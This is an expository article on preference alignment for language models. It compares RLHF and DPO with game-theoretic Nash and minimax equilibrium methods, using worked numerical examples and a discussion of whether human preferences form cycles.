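# Preference alignment as equilibrium-finding: iterative methods compared with RLHF and DPO

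## RLHF, DPO and the reward assumption they share

Preference alignment trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. It usually follows pre-training, which teaches the model to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate example answers. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns the judgements into a numerical score and trains the model to score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, has the same objective but uses a single supervised loss. A later family of methods drops the score and treats training as a game in which two players each submit a response to a judge. The goal is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time.

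*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea behind RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. In this approach, an agent infers its objective from comparisons between behaviours, without a numerical reward. The name RLHF came into use about a decade later.

### Prompts, policies and comparisons

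A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response y is the text the model returns. The model writes y one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token has a probability given everything before it. The product of those probabilities is π(y|x), the probability of the whole response. The model is therefore a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The formulas below omit x because they consider one prompt at a time.

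A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a verdict, with the winner usually written y_w and the loser y_l. The preference oracle is the person or model that gives the verdict, and P(y ≻ y') is the probability that it prefers y to y'. This has to be a probability because judges disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Each verdict in a dataset is therefore better treated as one random sample from P than as a fact about the two responses.

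One more tool is necessary, a measure of how far a policy has moved from where it began. The starting point is the reference policy π_ref, normally the supervised fine-tuned model, and the measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose π_ref gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37, using natural logarithms. It becomes infinite if the new policy gives any probability to a response that π_ref never produces.

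### The RLHF pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues extended earlier work on summarisation and stylistic continuation into the standard method for training instruction-following models. They first produced π_ref by fine-tuning GPT-3 on contractor-written answers to about 13,000 prompts.

Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number r(y).

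What connects the number to the pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(y ≻ y') = σ( r(y) − r(y') ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability that a response wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. In their survey of the field, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the formula from a simple model of choice in which the judge perceives each score plus some random noise and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, this model gives the logistic formula.

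Training fits r by maximum likelihood, making the recorded verdicts as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ). If 80 out of 100 judges prefer one response, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is log(80/20), about 1.39.

The last step is the reinforcement learning proper. The policy starts at π_ref and training pushes it to maximise

J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

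where the average runs over responses that π itself produces. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards responses unlike any the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean little, and could also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Because text consists of discrete tokens, nobody can simply differentiate this objective through the sampled words. The usual optimiser is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works in a loop:

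1. Sample responses from the current policy and score them with the reward model, subtracting the KL penalty.
2. Estimate, with a second network called the critic, what score to expect at each point in a response. The advantage of a token is how far the outcome beat that expectation.
3. Raise the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lower the others, but clip the update so that no token gains from moving beyond a narrow band around its old probability.
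4. Go back to the first step with the updated policy.

RLHF with PPO already trains on fresh samples from the current model, although later papers often present fresh sampling as an advance over "RLHF" when their actual baseline is DPO. However, most of the human judgements used in RLHF are of responses from earlier models. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses and refitting the reward model, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models. The reward model stays fixed during the PPO loop, so it has to generalise to whatever the policy has begun to write.

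### From RLHF to DPO

PPO is laborious because it keeps several networks in memory and generates text throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) avoids PPO by starting from the older result that the RLHF objective has an exact solution.

Take any reward r and define

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β )

Z is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this definition into J(π) and collecting terms gives

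J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_r)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_r. The optimum is therefore π_r, which reweights the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β). The smaller β is, the more a difference in reward changes the odds between two responses. A one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds by about 22,000 when β = 0.1, but by only 2.7 when β = 1.

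The formula is useless as a recipe for training, because Z is a sum over every possible response. But it also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π_r(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z is the same for both. It cancels:

P(y_w ≻ y_l) = σ( β log( π_r(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π_r(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) )

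Nothing is left on the right-hand side except probabilities that a language model can compute. The final move is to put the policy in training, π, in the place of π_r and fit it by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model. The DPO loss on one pair is

L = −log σ( β log( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) )

Each term of the form β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward. No separate reward model remains, and no sampling during training.

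For example, suppose β = 1 and the reference policy gives the winner probability 0.10 and the loser 0.40. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) Before training, π equals π_ref, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. After some updates, the policy gives the winner 0.15 and the loser 0.30. The implicit rewards are now log 1.5 = 0.41 and log 0.75 = −0.29, a gap of 0.69. The implied probability that the winner is preferred is σ(0.69) = 2/3, and the loss has fallen to 0.41. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient weights each pair by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong ordering. Here that weight has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, so the next update is smaller. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still orders badly.

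The policy in this example still writes the losing response twice as often as the winning one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses cases like this to show that the DPO loss can fall while the model still favours the worse answer, because the loss measures improvement over π_ref. It concludes that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if π_ref does not disfavour the winners too strongly. The observation is right and is a useful practical warning, but the conclusion goes too far. If two thirds of judges prefer y_w, the true reward gap is log 2, and the RLHF optimum for this pair also leaves the loser twice as likely. The paper itself describes that outcome as RLHF's optimal trade-off. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) had already proved that the two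 optima coincide when the Bradley–Terry model holds, with no condition on how π_ref ranks a pair.

The equivalence between RLHF and DPO assumes exact optimization, a policy that can represent any distribution, and data that cover the responses in question, and each of these conditions can fail.

DPO can shift probability to responses that the preference data don't cover. Zeng and colleagues show this in a toy case with three responses. π_ref splits its probability between the first two, and the only comparison in the data ranks the first above the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second response has probability zero, wherever the freed probability goes, so some of it can go to the third response, which the data don't include. The RLHF optimum never does this, because the KL penalty for giving any probability to a response that π_ref never produces is infinite.

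DPO can also fail when the policy class is restricted. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs an example in which DPO lowers the true reward even with unlimited Bradley–Terry data and perfect optimisation, while two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise it. The direction in which DPO moves the policy in that example depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset, which should be irrelevant.

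Near-certain preferences cause another problem. If the data contain only one judgment on a pair, as is common, the empirical preference is 100% and the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. DPO's loss then keeps falling until the rejected response has probability zero, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids the worst of this because reward models happen to underfit in practice, so their reward gaps stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy.

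DPO spread despite this. In the original experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, though some later comparisons have favoured PPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that it took until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work.

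### Where the training responses come from

DPO as first described also changed how the data is collected. It samples pairs from π_ref once, has humans label them, and trains on that fixed set. Its inventors expected most people to use a public dataset instead, with responses from another model. In that case, they advised fine-tuning on the winning responses first, so that π_ref would more closely resemble the source of the data.

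*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines three terms that the rest of the subject relies on. Offline training uses a fixed dataset and never samples from the model being trained. Purely on-policy training samples from the latest policy, updates on those samples immediately and does not reuse them. Batched on-policy training repeatedly samples a dataset of responses from the current model and trains on it, perhaps for several passes. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that they use the last term loosely, since their own batches also include answers from a stronger teacher model.

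These are points on a scale, which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) measures by s, the number of training updates between refreshes of the sampling model. When s = 1, the newest weights generate every response. If the sampling model is never refreshed, training is offline.

The DPO loss can be applied to new data as well as to a fixed dataset. Iterative DPO samples pairs of responses from the current model, has an oracle label them, applies the same loss and repeats. This is done because the model changes during training, so a fixed dataset becomes less and less informative about the model's current responses. Offline training cannot detect that probability has shifted to a response like the third one in the toy example.

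### One score per response

RLHF and DPO both rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a score that does not depend on the response it is compared with. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues distinguish two approximations in RLHF. The first is that pointwise scores can stand in for pairwise preferences, and the second is that a reward model fitted to old responses will generalise to new ones. DPO avoids the second approximation by removing the reward model, but it still relies fully on the first.

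The premise rules out cycles. Suppose an oracle prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each more than half the time. Under Bradley–Terry, a response wins more than half the time exactly when its score is higher, so:

- a over b requires r(a) > r(b);
- b over c requires r(b) > r(c), and hence r(a) > r(c);
- c over a requires r(c) > r(a), which contradicts the line before.

More data or a larger reward model cannot fix this. If each preference in the cycle holds with probability 2/3 and the three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the fitted model predicts a probability of 1/2 for every pair, as if the judges had no preference. RLHF and DPO would then both keep the relative odds of a, b and c the same as in π_ref.

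Besides ruling out cycles, Bradley–Terry fixes how win rates combine. If a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, the model implies that a beats c 88% of the time, even if judges' actual preferences differ. Near 100%, small gains in win rate also correspond to large gains in reward. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds about 2.3 points of reward, the same as raising it from 50% to 91%. A policy that maximises reward therefore need not be the one that wins most often.

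This suggests two changes to the recipe. The first is to remove the score and train against the pairwise oracle directly, which requires a new definition of the best policy because there is no longer a score to maximise. The second is to keep the objective, whatever it is, and sample new responses from the current model each round. Either change can be made without the other, since iterative DPO can resample while keeping the Bradley–Terry model, and a pairwise objective can in principle be trained on a fixed dataset. Papers that propose equilibrium methods often make both changes at once and compare the result with offline DPO, so the comparison doesn't show how much of any gain comes from each change.

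## Alignment as a two-player game

Without a score, the best policy has to be defined by comparisons alone. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the policy with the highest win rate against whichever policy beats it most often, and most later work uses this definition. Alignment then becomes a game between two policies, and the goal is to find an equilibrium of that game.

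### The game and its value

The oracle gives P(y ≻ y') for two single responses. To compare two policies, draw one response from each, ask the oracle, and average:

P(π ≻ π') = Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y')

With many prompts, the average also runs over prompts, but a policy can choose its responses to each prompt separately, so it is enough to analyse a single prompt. The only assumption about the oracle is that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to one, which implies that every policy wins exactly half the time against itself. A judge that favours whichever response comes first violates this assumption, unless one averages its verdicts over both orders.

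The objective of Munos and colleagues is

π* = argmax_π min_π' P(π ≻ π')

For each candidate π, the inner minimum finds the opponent π' that π is least likely to beat, and the outer maximum picks the π with the best chance against its worst opponent. One player receives P(π ≻ π') and the other receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'), so the game is constant-sum. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) rescales the payoff to 2P − 1, which makes the game zero-sum. It calls the solution a minimax winner, a term from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The solution is also called a von Neumann winner or a maximal lottery.

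The value of the game, meaning the win rate when both players choose as well as they can, is one half. No policy can guarantee more, because the opponent can always copy it. Some policy can guarantee one half, by von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Because the win rate is linear in each player's probabilities, the theorem implies that it makes no difference which player has to reveal a policy first. A player who chooses second can secure one half by copying, so a player who chooses first can secure it too. When both players use a policy with this guarantee, neither can gain by switching, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

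The theorem holds only if policies can randomise. If one response wins at least half the time against every other, always giving that response is an equilibrium. If no such response exists, each response loses to some other more than half the time, so an equilibrium must spread its probability over several. Language models already randomise, since they sample their responses.

Randomising helps because neither player sees the other's response before choosing. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) studies a different game, in which a leader responds first and a follower reads that response before writing its own. The leader gains nothing by randomising in this game, and without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, it can always give the response that does best against its strongest counter-response.

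### An example with three responses

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference from RLHF with three responses and three groups of people. Each group has one firm preference and is split evenly on the other two pairs. A small number ε controls the sizes of the groups. With ε = 0.1 they are:

- 23.3% of people, who always prefer y2 to y1;
- 38.3%, who always prefer y1 to y3;
- 38.3%, who always prefer y3 to y2.

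For the first pair, y2 gets all of the first group and half of everyone else, so P(y2 ≻ y1) = 0.233 + 0.383 = 0.617, after rounding. The same sum for the other pairs gives P(y1 ≻ y3) = 0.692 and P(y3 ≻ y2) = 0.692, so the preferences form a cycle.

If a dataset contains each pair equally often, Bradley–Terry rewards rank the responses by their average win rate, which is 0.54 for y1, 0.50 for y3 and 0.46 for y2. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) explains that this ranking makes reward maximisation equivalent to the Borda count, a classical voting rule. A policy that maximises reward without a penalty therefore always gives y1, even though y2 beats y1 62% of the time.

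A KL penalty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The fitted rewards are about 0.1 for y1, 0 for y3 and −0.1 for y2. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, RLHF would produce y1 67% of the time, y3 24% and y2 only 9%, even though y2 beats y1.

The equilibrium gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 0.383, 0.383 and 0.233. To check it, play each response against this mixture:

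- y1 wins 0.383 × 0.5 + 0.383 × 0.383 + 0.233 × 0.692 = 0.50
- y2 wins 0.383 × 0.617 + 0.383 × 0.5 + 0.233 × 0.308 = 0.50
- y3 wins 0.383 × 0.308 + 0.383 × 0.692 + 0.233 × 0.5 = 0.50

No single response does better than half, so no mixture of them can either.

Munos and colleagues argue that this near-even mixture reflects the diversity of the population better than a single answer does. They add that it changes smoothly as ε passes through zero, whereas the unpenalised reward optimum jumps there from always y1 to always y2. Both points are fair, but the mixture does not represent the groups proportionally. The smallest group's choice, y2, gets 38% of the probability, while y3, the choice of 38% of people, gets 23%. In a three-way cycle like this one, a response's share depends on how lopsided the contest is between the other two.

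Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that the optimal policies of reward-based RLHF and DPO can differ from the equilibrium. In their simulation of three populations choosing among three options, their equilibrium method found almost exactly the right mixture. A policy trained on a reward model typically settled on a single option far from that mixture, even though the researchers kept refitting the reward model during training.

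### The duality gap

A policy that isn't an equilibrium can still be close to one, and the duality gap measures how close:

DualGap(π) = max_π' P(π' ≻ π) − min_π'' P(π ≻ π'')

The first term is the win rate of the strongest opponent against π. The second is what π has left against its strongest opponent. They sum to one, so the gap is twice the strongest opponent's win rate, minus one. It is never negative, and as Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, note, it reaches zero exactly at an equilibrium. In the three-response example:

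| Policy | Strongest opponent | Its win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always y1 | y2 | 61.7% | 0.233 |
| Always y2 | y3 | 69.2% | 0.383 |
| Always y3 | y1 | 69.2% | 0.383 |
| One third each | y1 | 52.5% | 0.050 |
| Equilibrium | none better than even | 50.0% | 0 |

The even mixture requires no knowledge of the preferences at all and still has a much smaller gap than the reward-maximising answer.

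Researchers can compute the gap exactly only in small games. With three responses, they can try each opponent, but they cannot search every response a real language model could produce. Win rates against a few rival models give a lower bound on the gap, since a stronger opponent may exist that nobody has trained.

### One fixed opponent is an easier target

Several methods compare the policy with a fixed opponent μ, usually the reference policy. One is the method Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed alongside their critique of DPO. The win rate P(y ≻ μ) gives each response a single score, so the problem is ordinary reward maximisation again. This approach needs no Bradley–Terry assumption, but the solution depends on the choice of μ.

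The best reply to an even mixture of the three responses is to always give y1. The best reply to that policy is to always give y2, the best reply to always giving y2 is to always give y3, and the best reply to always giving y3 is to always give y1 again. A procedure that keeps computing the best reply to the last policy therefore cycles through these three policies and never reaches an equilibrium, which is a policy that is a best reply to itself.

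Munos and colleagues compared two training opponents on a summarisation task, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. They trained one model against the fixed supervised model and another against a blend of mostly its own current policy and a small share of the supervised model. The first model beat the supervised model 94% of the time but lost to the second 84% of the time.

This result is weaker support for a moving opponent than it appears, because some of the difference must come from how well the training worked and not from the choice of target. The first model was trained as a best reply to the supervised model, so apart from the effect of the KL penalty, it should have beaten that model more often than any other policy does. The second model beat it more often, winning 98% of the time. Munos and colleagues used the same untuned settings for all their game-based methods and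 say that they did not mean the experiment to establish a winner.

### When reward and equilibrium agree

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy can be any distribution over responses, the two approaches coincide. The response with the highest reward wins at least half the time against every other response, so always giving it is an equilibrium and also maximises reward.

Even when preferences contain no cycles, a reward model can fail to rank the equilibrium response first. Suppose a beats both b and c 51% of the time, while b beats c 99% of the time. The equilibrium is to always give a. But b has an average win rate of 74% against 51% for a, so a reward model fitted to evenly sampled pairs ranks b first. The fitted rewards don't show that b's high average comes entirely from its wins over c.

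Even when the Bradley–Terry model is exact, the two approaches can give different results if the policy is restricted. An appendix to the paper by Munos and colleagues gives an example with three responses, here u, v and w, whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2. The model implies that v beats u 90% of the time and w 82% of the time, while w beats u 67% of the time. Without a restriction on the policy, both approaches pick v.

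Now suppose that every policy must give u exactly twice the probability of v. A policy that splits all its probability between u and v has an average reward of (2/3) × 0 + (1/3) × log 9 = 0.73. Always giving w has a reward of log 2 = 0.69, so the mixture of u and v maximises reward. But w beats that mixture with probability (2/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(2/11) = 50/99, slightly more than half, so always giving w is the equilibrium in this restricted set.

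The two objectives disagree because the restriction forces a choice between a steady middling response and a gamble on a very good one. The gamble scores differently under each objective, since reward increases with the full size of v's lead, while a win rate cannot exceed one. A KL penalty can act as a soft version of the same restriction, for instance by keeping u and v near the reference policy's two-to-one ratio. Nearly all practical methods use such a penalty, so RLHF and the game can have different optima even when the oracle fits Bradley–Terry perfectly.

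### The regularised game

Equilibrium methods usually keep the penalty too, for much the same reason as RLHF. Munos and colleagues add that the reference policy may be known to be safe. The payoff becomes

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π‖π_ref) + τ KL(π'‖π_ref)

A penalty for moving away from π_ref lowers each player's payoff and raises the opponent's by the same amount. The game therefore remains constant-sum, and its value is still one half.

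For a fixed opponent π', the best reply has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with the win rate in place of the reward and τ in place of β:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π')/τ ) / Z

At equilibrium the policy is its own opponent, so π appears on both sides:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π)/τ ) / Z

Economists call a solution of this kind a quantal response equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) describes this equation as the fixed point that every method in the family is designed to reach. The equation also limits the effect of one-sided verdicts. Because a win rate lies between 0 and 1, the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), whereas a Bradley–Terry reward gap is unbounded.

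The original game can have many equilibria. If judges are indifferent between the two strongest responses, for example, any mixture of the two will do. The regularised game has exactly one, and the proof is short. Suppose two policies π and ρ both solve the equation. Take logarithms of each, subtract one from the other, multiply by π(y) − ρ(y) and add up over all responses. The constants drop out, leaving

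KL(π‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) = (1/τ) [ P(π ≻ π) − P(π ≻ ρ) − P(ρ ≻ π) + P(ρ ≻ ρ) ]

The bracket is 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0 for any preferences. Two KL divergences that sum to zero must both be zero, so π and ρ are the same policy.

Regularisation makes the solution unique, but that solution can be beaten in the original game. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, call this an unavoidable bias. In the three-response example, with a reference policy that treats all three equally and τ = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium is about 0.403, 0.313 and 0.284. Always giving y1 beats it 51.8% of the time. With τ = 0.01, the best opponent wins only 50.1% of the time. As τ grows, the solution approaches the reference policy.

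What remains of the guarantee follows from the payoff. At the regularised equilibrium π*, P_τ(π* ≻ π') is at least one half for every opponent, so

P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 − τ [ KL(π'‖π_ref) − KL(π*‖π_ref) ]

π* loses at most half the time to any policy that is at least as close to π_ref. A policy further from π_ref may win more than half the time, but the extra distance limits by how much. Gölz and colleagues prove the matching result that the penalised game is equivalent to one in which both players must stay within a fixed KL distance of π_ref.

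### Dependence on the training data

A second argument for pairwise models, made by Munos and colleagues, is that a reward model depends on which responses the labellers happened to compare, while a pairwise model essentially does not.

For reward models they prove it. If both responses in each pair come independently from a distribution π, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against π. Individual match-ups can still be wrong. Change π and the averages change, and the ranking can change with them. In the three-response example:

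- with even sampling, y1 has the highest reward;
- if 60% of the sampled responses are y1 and 20% each of the others, y2 comes first, with an average win rate of 53%;
- if 60% are y2 and 20% each of the others, y3 comes first, with 58%.

The people and their preferences are the same in all three cases. A pairwise model takes both responses as input and learns P(y ≻ y') for each pair separately, so with unlimited data it learns the same probabilities, and therefore gives the same equilibrium, under any sampling that covers every pair. Munos and colleagues add that one can keep a pairwise model over several rounds of data collection and update it with new comparisons, whereas a reward model has to be relearned as the distribution shifts.

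Gölz and colleagues describe a case where the dependence can lead RLHF to favor whichever of two responses, a and b, is far less useful to people on average. Nearly all the comparisons involve a third response, c, so the rewards of a and b mostly reflect how each compares with c. But the reference policy almost never produces c, so RLHF chooses between a and b based mostly on comparisons with a response that the trained policy will hardly ever produce.

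The proof for reward models applies only when Bradley–Terry fails. If Bradley–Terry holds exactly, the true rewards fit every pair, so the sampling makes no difference in the limit. A pairwise model therefore helps here by avoiding a wrong assumption, and its advantage grows with how wrong that assumption is.

The other limit is finite data. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a pairwise model's accuracy on a given pair depends on how many comparisons the data contains near that pair. In an example from Pásztor and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, but the dataset has no comparisons of A and C. A reward model trained on this data predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true rate is 33%. They contrast this with the Nash solution, which they call independent of the dataset. That is true of the equilibrium of the real preferences, but a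 pairwise model trained on the same data would also lack comparisons of A and C, so its prediction for that pair would be a guess.

Rare responses cause a milder form of the same problem. In the finite-sample bound of Gölz and colleagues, the main error term for the equilibrium policy is inversely proportional to how often the rarest response is sampled. Halving that frequency doubles the error term, and offsetting the increase takes about four times as many comparisons.

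Small errors can also have large effects. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* that an equilibrium may depend on preference margins too small to distinguish from noise. In the three-response example, if P(y2 ≻ y1) is 0.51 and the other two probabilities are unchanged, the equilibrium gives y1 and y2 about 49% each. At 0.49, y1 beats both other responses and the equilibrium gives it 100%. Telling 0.51 from 0.49 takes thousands of comparisons of that one pair. The smoothness that Munos and colleagues point to near ε = 0 does not extend to this threshold. The regularised equilibrium is unique and changes continuously with the preferences, so it does not jump, but it can still change quickly when τ is small.

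Ahmed and colleagues respond by letting the opponent also choose the preference probabilities, within a set distance of the estimates, and looking for the policy that does best in the worst case. According to *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), most existing analyses instead treat the preference game as fixed and known, and examine only how quickly an algorithm finds the equilibrium.

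## Whether preferences form cycles, and what policy to want when they do

Much of the case for the preference game depends on cycles, which no reward model can represent. One person may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. A cycle can also appear when people's votes are added together, even if each person has a consistent ranking.

### Cycles within one person

The psychologist Amos Tversky produced the classic examples of individual cycles in 1969, using gambles and participants he had screened for the tendency. Neighbouring gambles in a series had such similar odds of winning that people chose the larger prize, but the odds at the two ends of the series differed enough that people chose the better odds. Readers of text could similarly choose the better-written of two almost equally accurate answers at each step, until the total loss of accuracy becomes too large to ignore.

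Such cycles are hard to tell from noise. Someone who is indifferent between three responses and picks at random from each pair will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Even a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, produces one about 13% of the time. Counting cycles when each pair is judged only once therefore proves little. Repeated comparisons of all three pairs are more informative, because a Bradley–Terry judge produces cycles in both directions equally often, while a judge with a real cycle favours one direction.

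Some ways of collecting data also hide cycles in an individual's preferences. In Ouyang et al., for example, labellers ranked several responses at once, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

Pásztor and colleagues cite several works as evidence that human preferences form cycles, including a 2022 economics paper by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani. Evidence that people sometimes choose in cycles is not enough on its own to estimate how often they would do so with chat responses.

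### Cycles from pooling consistent people

The second kind of cycle can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three responses a, b, c, a third rank them b, c, a, and a third rank them c, a, b. Then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. In a 2001 study, Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard found a real example in Danish voters' preferences among candidates for prime minister.

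Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask how often pooling labellers' preferences should produce cycles among a language model's responses. They assume that every labeller strictly ranks all n responses, and that one response "beats" another if most labellers prefer it. They use a deliberately weak test of a reward model, which only has to score the winner of each pair above the loser, by any margin. If there are no ties, some reward model passes this test exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

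Checking for cycles of length three is enough, because any longer cycle implies one. If the third response in a longer cycle beats the first, the first three responses form a cycle. If the first beats the third, dropping the second leaves a shorter cycle, and the same argument applies to it.

With only three responses, cycles are uncommon. When Liu and colleagues drew the population shares of the six possible rankings at random, about 6% of the draws gave a cycle. But the number of triples grows quickly with the number of responses. If three labellers each rank at random, a given triple has a 1/18 chance of being cyclic. If 300 responses are split into 100 separate triples, the chance that none of them is cyclic is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. Counting the other triples can only lower that chance.

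Liu and colleagues prove a bound of this form for three or more labellers:

Probability of a cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n)

The bound holds if all rankings are equally likely. It also holds under the Luce model if the weights assigned to responses stay within fixed limits as n grows. In that model, each response has a positive weight, and a labeller builds a ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight among those left. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will almost surely fail to capture human preferences, and that RLHF will therefore misrepresent them.

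This conclusion is too strong, because the theorem concerns majority votes by a panel of fixed size. Under the Luce model, the probability that a randomly chosen person ranks response i above response j is λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of log λ. The population as a whole therefore has no cycles (apart from ties between responses of equal weight), and a reward model trained on enough people would represent its preferences exactly. The cycles arise because a small panel's majority often differs from the population's. If one response has twice the weight of another, two thirds of people prefer it, but a panel of three votes for the other response 26% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a panel of 101.

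Real populations may not follow the Luce model. Cycles like Condorcet's, which come from distinct groups with different rankings, persist no matter how many people vote. The theorem does not establish how common such groups are, which is an empirical question.

The effect of a cycle also depends on whether another response beats every response in it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, y1 beats y2 and y2 beats y3, each 51% of the time, and y3 beats y1 54% of the time. A fourth response, y4, beats all three by small margins. The equilibrium policy always gives y4, and a reward model fitted to evenly sampled pairs also ranks y4 first, so the cycle among the other three does not harm the final policy.

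A response like y4, which beats every other, is a Condorcet winner. Without one, the equilibrium must be a mixture of responses, and Liu and colleagues prove that it includes at least three if there are no ties. They also show that a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labellers, the probability falls roughly as 1/√n, and with larger panels it falls faster, approaching 1/n. They present this as good news for minority preferences, since with many responses the equilibrium will almost always be a mixture. But this result also assumes a fixed panel. In a large Luce population where one response has the highest weight, that response is a Condorcet winner and the equilibrium policy always produces it.

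### Measured rates

Two papers report how often preferences among language-model responses form cycles, and both use learned models in place of people. Pásztor and colleagues trained five small reward models on human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and used them as voters to compare 20 responses to each prompt, five from each of four language models. The majority votes contained at least one cycle for 57% of prompts.

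That figure is hard to generalize to people. The five scorers agreed with held-out human ratings only 59% to 78% of the time, so some of the cycles may come from scoring errors. The scorers also measure qualities that conflict by design, since the researchers counted shorter and simpler responses as better. And 20 responses contain 1,140 triples, so there are many chances for a cycle to appear. Most of the prompts with any cycles had fewer than ten.

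A rate per triple is easier to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues report that 1.4% of triples were cyclic under PairRM, a learned judge that reads both responses together. The best Bradley–Terry fit differed from PairRM's probabilities by 3.1 percentage points on average. At that rate of cyclic triples, a set of 20 responses would contain about 16. The two results are compatible because a judge can be close to Bradley–Terry on nearly every comparison and still produce cycles for many prompts.

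### Do pairwise models predict choices better?

A more practical test of the reward assumption is whether dropping it improves predictions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, compare reward models with a pairwise model that gives each response a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version the vector has two coordinates, (u, v), and the model predicts

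P(y ≻ y') = σ( u v' − v u' )

If v is 1 for every response, this reduces to σ(u − u'), the Bradley–Terry model. But three unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle give a cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time. Larger versions sum several such terms, with weights that depend on the prompt.

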